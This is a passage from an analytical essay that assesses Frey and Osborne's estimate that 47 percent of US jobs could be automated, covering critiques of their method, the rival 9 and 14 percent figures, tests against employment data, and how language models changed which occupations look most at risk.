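Frey and Osborne had anticipated some of this. They labelled only the occupations they were surest about, relied on the model to correct mistaken labels, and pointed to the 100 random splits as evidence that small changes to the training set would matter little. This is a good answer to the charge that a few labels were careless, but not to the charge that the whole group was too optimistic about machines, since the model would then have learned that optimism from their labels.

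The choice of variables is also open to dispute. Coelli and Borland counted 246 job characteristics in O*NET and found no detailed justification for these nine. Some of the nine also seem to vary with risk in the wrong direction. Manual dexterity averages 22 in low-risk occupations and 36 in high-risk ones, although robots' lack of dexterity is supposed to make such work harder to automate.

Coelli and Borland's regression partly explains this. Among occupations with similar ratings on the other eight variables, those that needed more manual dexterity, or more work in cramped spaces, were less likely to be labelled automatable. Manual jobs usually require little originality or persuasion, which raises their scores enough to hide the effect of dexterity. The regression also implies that jobs with more negotiation are easier to automate. This makes little sense, but a regression with nine overlapping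 variables and only 70 occupations can easily produce such a result. A more basic doubt is whether the model treats bottlenecks as bottlenecks. If a machine can't do one essential part of a job, the job shouldn't count as fully automatable, however well the machine does the rest.

Brandes and Wattenhofer (2016), in *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box*, looked for scores that made no sense. They first split each occupation's score among its tasks, so that similar tasks in different occupations got similar probabilities. Then they removed one occupation at a time and rebuilt its score from similar tasks elsewhere. For more than half of the occupations, the rebuilt score was within 20 percentage points of the original. But compensation and benefits managers fell from 96 percent to 9, and supervisors of production workers rose from 1.6 percent to 83. Brandes and Wattenhofer preferred their own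 figure for the managers and thought the right figure for the supervisors lay between the two.

They also noticed that computer programmers scored 0.48 and developers of applications 0.04, though the two occupations share many tasks. These errors go in both directions and may partly cancel out in the total, so they cast more doubt on the score of any single occupation than on the 47 percent. (Brandes and Wattenhofer credit the labels to 70 machine-learning experts, and Stephany and Lorenz repeat the number. Frey and Osborne mention only "a group", so somebody may have confused the experts with the 70 occupations.)

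### Why other estimates came out at 9 and 14 percent

The best-known rival estimate comes from Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*. They used an international survey in which workers report what they do at work. After estimating how these answers related to Frey and Osborne's scores, they predicted a risk for each worker and counted those above 70 percent. They found that 9 percent of jobs were automatable on average across 21 countries, from 6 percent in Korea to 12 percent in Austria. They said the figure was lower than Frey and Osborne's because people in the same occupation do different things. For example, a bookkeeper who also advises clients is harder to replace than one who only enters figures.

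In *Automation, skills use and training* (2018), Nedelkoska and Quintini used the same survey with the original expert assessments and a finer classification of occupations. Their estimate was 14 percent of jobs in 32 countries, or more than 66 million, according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018). According to the New Statesman, their figure for the United States was 10 percent.

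Osborne and Frey doubted that differences within occupations could explain such a large gap. They argued that one truck driver's work is much like another's, and that companies can simplify tasks to suit a machine. Farm labourers in 1900 did somewhat different work depending on soil and weather, but in rich countries nearly all of them eventually adopted the tractor. They also objected that Arntz and colleagues had used workers' sex, education and income as predictors. A female taxi driver with a PhD would then appear safer from self-driving cars than a man who had driven a taxi for decades. This objection is strong because a self-driving car could replace either driver equally well.

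Coelli and Borland, who are critical of the 47 percent estimate, agree that differences within occupations are not the main reason for the 9 percent estimate. They point out that the survey data use only 39 broad occupational groups, which blurs the differences between occupations.

Stephany and Lorenz found that the choice of model was another reason. They asked 35 Austrian experts, 21 in machine learning and 14 from companies, about the country's 100 most common occupations. In one version of their model, they kept only the occupations on which at least 75 percent of the experts agreed and coded each as 0 or 1. In the other, they used the share of experts who had said yes. For drivers of cars, taxis and vans, that share was 76 percent, so they were coded as 1 in the first version and 0.76 in the second. The first version produced many predictions near 0 and 1, while the second produced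 a bell-shaped distribution with few workers above 0.7. The ranking of broad occupational groups hardly changed.

Arntz and colleagues also started from fractions. Much of the gap between 47 and 9 percent therefore seems to come from how each model handles uncertainty, and the fixed cut-off at 0.7 then widens it.

The 14 percent needs a different explanation. Osborne and Frey criticised Nedelkoska and Quintini for using a linear model, which was less accurate at reproducing the labels. But linearity alone can't account for the low figure, because Coelli and Borland's linear model put 54 percent of US employees above 70 percent risk. The survey data, the choice of predictors and the cut-off probably matter more. A further 32 percent of jobs in Nedelkoska and Quintini's study had a risk between 50 and 70 percent, so a cut-off of 50 percent would have raised their headline figure to 46 percent.

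Both estimates derive from the same 70 labels, so neither is an independent check on what machines can do. If the Oxford group overestimated what machines can do, 9 and 14 percent are probably too high as well. A later OECD working paper, *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, avoids this problem by using a new survey of AI experts. They rated about 100 separate skills and abilities, which the researchers then matched to occupations through O*NET, so nobody had to judge a whole occupation at once.

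## The 47 percent estimate against employment data

The US economy added 16 million jobs between 2013 and September 2022, according to *Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. That growth refutes the popular version of the estimate, in which nearly half of all jobs vanish. It is little evidence for or against the estimate itself, because total employment mostly follows population and the business cycle.

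A fairer test compares employment growth in high-risk occupations with growth in the rest. If Frey and Osborne correctly identified the work that machines were about to take over, and employers then bought the machines, employment in high-risk occupations should have fallen or at least grown more slowly. If it didn't, the comparison wouldn't show whether the machines were less capable than predicted, employers didn't buy them, or higher demand offset the labour saved.

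### Tests on the years before generative AI

Coelli and Borland compared the estimates with the change in US employment from 2013 to 2018 for 701 of the 702 occupations, giving large occupations more weight. High-risk occupations grew by about 7.4 percent and the others by 10.9 percent, a difference that could well be due to chance (p = 0.148). The full scores predicted growth better than the high-risk label did. Growth was 6.6 percentage points lower at a score of 1 than at a score of 0, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). But the scores accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in growth. The number of personal care aides, whom Frey and Osborne put at high risk, grew from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

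Coelli and Borland then used an older classification, which sorts occupations by whether the work is routine and whether it is cognitive or manual. Routine cognitive occupations (office and sales jobs) grew by about 1 percent, while the other three groups grew by 11 or 12 percent. When they added these groups to the regression, the effect of the score fell to 2.7 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The two measures overlap heavily, since 81 percent of routine cognitive employment was in high-risk occupations.

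This result counts against Frey and Osborne's claim that existing frameworks were inadequate for technology that goes beyond routine tasks. It is weaker evidence against their ranking, because clerical work, which they had given high scores, did lag behind. But anyone who had read the economics of the previous decade would also have scored clerical work high.

ITIF compared Frey and Osborne's scores with job losses from 2013 to 2021 and found a correlation of 0.26, which would explain about 7 percent of the variation between occupations. Employment of insurance underwriters, who had one of the highest scores, grew by 16.4 percent, while employment of recreational therapists, who had the lowest, fell by 8.9 percent. ITIF treats the weak correlation as proof that Frey and Osborne were wrong, although occupations with higher scores did tend to lose more jobs, as Frey and Osborne would have expected.

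The most favourable result comes from the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), which covers 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by 6 percent in the riskier half of occupations and by 18 percent in the safer half. Time in the job also fell more where the risk was higher, by about a month for every extra 10 percentage points of risk. The OECD concluded that its risk estimates had been good predictors. These were the OECD's own estimates, used for its 14 percent figure, but they derive from the same 70 labels as the 47 percent estimate.

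The OECD's gap looks larger than Coelli and Borland's because the OECD used 38 broad occupational groups, gave small and large groups equal weight, and did not check whether routine work alone would have predicted the same pattern. There were also big exceptions to the pattern. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk but the second-fastest growth. Countries with more jobs at risk in 2012 did not have slower employment growth afterwards, and there were signs that their productivity had grown faster, which could have lowered prices and raised demand.

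In the 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Handel examined 27 occupations that well-known writers on automation had used as examples. Earlier computers had little effect on ten of them, including truck drivers, janitors and interpreters, so a decline in these jobs would point to robots or AI. Instead, employment in them grew by 13.9 percent between 2008 and 2018, twice as fast as total employment. Employment in the other 17, which older software had already affected, grew by 2.7 percent. Handel found no sign of a break with earlier trends. However, the sample tests the writers' choice of examples and only indirectly tests Frey and Osborne's scores, since it includes surgeons and lawyers, whom they considered fairly safe.

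Frey and Osborne had complained that the bureau's projections lag behind technology, and in some cases they were right. The bureau expected the number of telemarketers to fall by 11 percent between 2008 and 2018, but it fell by 51 percent. It expected a 3 percent decline in computer programmers, and the actual decline was 41 percent. But it also underestimated growth among customer service representatives. For the 27 occupations together, its projected growth of 7.8 percent was close to the actual 7.5 percent.

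The table's figures for individual occupations come from the bureau's employment projections data, which include the self-employed. The figures for tellers are for 2010 and 2025.

| Occupation | 2013 score | Jobs in 2008 | Jobs in 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | 341,600 | 136,900 | −60% |
| Bank tellers | 0.98 | 560,000 (2010) | 339,200 (2025) | −39% |
| Cashiers | 0.97 | 3,550,000 | 3,600,900 | +1% |
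| Paralegals and legal assistants | 0.94 | 301,500 | 337,800 | +12% |
| Heavy truck drivers | 0.79 | 1,798,400 | 2,029,900 | +13% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | 2,252,400 | 3,018,800 | +34% |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 | 426,700 | 213,900 | −50% |
| Software developers, applications | 0.042 | not comparable | not comparable | |
| All occupations | | 150,930,000 | 162,797,000 | +8% |

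There are no usable figures for applications developers because the bureau now counts them together with systems developers. The bureau revised its classification in 2010 and again from 2019, so small changes in the other rows mean little. Some of the fall in the number of programmers may be due to programmers being retitled as developers, who do much of the same work.

Among occupations with scores above 0.9, employment changes ranged from a 60 percent loss to a 12 percent gain. Telemarketing is the strongest evidence for the estimate, but the occupation had already shrunk by 37 percent between 1999 and 2009, before the advances in machine learning that Frey and Osborne had in mind. Employment in truck driving, which they said would "soon" be automated, grew faster than the workforce as a whole.

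All these tests assume that automation affects employment. Scholl and Hanson (2019), in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, checked that assumption with 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 US job types were between 1999 and 2019. Jobs that became more automated did not, on average, lose workers or pay. The best predictors of automation were mundane job features, above all whether equipment sets the pace of work, and these predictors did not change over the 20 years. Two published measures of vulnerability to future automation predicted which jobs were already automated, but they added little predictive power once the mundane features were included.

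Hanson conceded in *Automation*, on Overcoming Bias, that the experts' standards may have drifted. Someone who called a job "highly automated" in 1999 might have called the same job "slightly automated" in 2019, which would hide a real increase. According to a May 2025 note on *No Recent Automation Revolution*, also on Overcoming Bias, five more years of data barely changed the results. If Scholl and Hanson are right, slow job losses are poor evidence that machines can't do the work, because even jobs that became more automated kept their workers.

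### How language models upset the order of risk

Frey and Osborne put the probability of automation at 0.038 for writers, 0.042 for applications developers and 0.047 for mathematicians. All three occupations require originality, which they had listed as a bottleneck to automation. Language models got around this bottleneck by learning from enormous numbers of examples, so programmers no longer had to specify what makes a paragraph or a piece of code good. By 2026 AI systems were writing much of the code at leading AI companies and had proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades.

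*The atomic structure of work* (2026), which describes a "decade-scale polar inversion" in exposure to AI, matched 653 occupations in the 2013 working paper and the 2017 journal article and found identical automation probabilities. Anyone who cites the 2017 version is therefore using a judgment about the machines of 2013.

Kristen Broady of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago compared Frey and Osborne's scores for 73 occupations with a newer measure based on what people use Microsoft's Copilot assistant for. The newer measure, which runs from 0 to 100 percent, averages 17 percent for occupations that Frey and Osborne put at high risk, 21 percent for medium risk and 28 percent for low risk. Mathematicians score 4.7 percent on the old scale and 39 percent on the new one, while roofers' helpers score 72 percent on the old scale and 1 percent on the new one. Telemarketers, however, are near the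 top of both lists.

The kind of job at risk has changed too. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compared automation risk scores from 2013 and language model exposure scores from 2023 with a Payscale survey of 2.7 million workers. Occupations with higher 2013 scores had clearly lower job satisfaction and meaning, while the relationship was slightly positive for the 2023 scores.

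Broady's data also cover 2019 to 2024, which includes ChatGPT's first two years. Over that period, employment fell by an average of 2.6 percent in the high-risk occupations and 6.3 percent in the medium-risk ones, and rose by 1.9 percent in the low-risk ones. Employment of telemarketers fell another 51 percent, but employment in the occupations most suited to AI grew overall.

Two entries strongly affect these averages. If each occupation counts equally, as seems to be the case, the 131 percent rise for fashion and other models raises the high-risk group's average from −6.4 to −2.6 percent. The low-risk group includes a 79 percent fall for "Surgical Assistants/Physician Assistants", which seems to compare two different occupations. Without these two entries, the gap between high and low risk would be about 13 points instead of 4.5. The larger gap would favor Frey and Osborne, but neither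 figure is strong evidence, because the 73 occupations come from a list of 80 chosen for another purpose and the period includes the pandemic.

### What Frey and Osborne have said since

In their 2023 reappraisal, Frey and Osborne declined to give a new headline number. Meyer (2023), in *'Generative AI is not yet an automation technology'*, quotes Frey as explaining that the technology "still requires a human in the loop". They expected companies to keep it away from work where mistakes could have serious consequences, partly because language models make things up. According to the Oxford Martin School, Osborne thought it would be confined for now to activities such as customer service and warehouse work. Frey and Osborne also thought that the more transactional a relationship was, the easier it would be to automate.

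Frey and Osborne's main worry had shifted from job losses to lower wages. A tool that helps a weak writer produce average prose lets more people compete for the same work. They compared this to Uber, which brought new drivers into the taxi trade and lowered drivers' earnings without replacing them. If that is the usual pattern, much of the damage will not appear in employment data.

Frey doubted that AI could be original. It could imitate Shakespeare, he told Meyer, but "if you want to do something entirely new, what do you prompt it for?" This doubt has held up poorly in mathematics. The reappraisal made the point better by arguing that AI does best where people know what to optimise for. That is true of mathematics, where a proof is either valid or not, but not of writing a novel.

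Frey, who produced the 47 percent estimate with Osborne, has more recently argued that AI's economic effects will disappoint. In his 2026 essay *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, published by Social Europe, he attributes this to a bottleneck that AI creates and earlier digital tools largely avoided, rather than to any weakness in the technology. He made a similar case in a November 2026 MoneyWeek interview, Partridge's *Carl Benedikt Frey* (2026), headed "Don't expect AI to work miracles". If output per worker rises slowly, labour per unit of output falls slowly, which leaves little room for AI to eliminate jobs on a large scale.

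### The labour market in 2026

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who works with researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, said in August 2026 that "there is still no sign of economy-wide job destruction", according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026). Brynjolfsson expects AI to affect entry-level jobs. Losses there could be easy to miss because, as Handel had noted, employers who need fewer people may not replace those who leave. The occupation then shrinks slowly and without layoffs.

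A hiring slowdown affects young people first, whatever causes it. To attribute a fall in entry-level jobs to AI, a researcher has to show that young workers did worse in occupations exposed to AI than in others, and that earlier over-hiring or high interest rates don't explain the difference.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. But Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he did not see a "significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market", as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. Both statements can be true, since Amodei was talking about the next few years and McCrory about the present.

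### Whether the estimate failed

ITIF considers the matter settled, arguing that the jobs still exist and that the method was flawed. It is right that there was no mass job loss, at least up to 2021. Frey and Osborne reply that they estimated what machines could do and never forecast how many jobs would be lost. But on that reading, employment data can neither refute nor confirm the estimate, so its defenders shouldn't count the fall in telemarketer employment as a success. To confirm the estimate, they would have to show that machines can do all the work of cashiers, paralegals and truck drivers.

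Others can say it is too soon to judge, because two decades from the forecast would be 2033. But job losses by then would not necessarily confirm Frey and Osborne's ranking of jobs by risk. Software developers and writers had some of the lowest scores. If AI replaces them first, total job losses could approach Frey and Osborne's figure even though they were wrong about which jobs are hard to automate.

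How much automation can happen by 2033 depends on employers as well as the technology. Generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, according to Chicago Booth Review. But employees can use a chatbot without their employer reorganising the department, and job losses usually come from reorganisation.

Many of the high-risk jobs are also physical. Software alone could do a paralegal's research, but an employer needs a cheap, reliable and dexterous robot to replace a fast-food cook or a roofer's helper.
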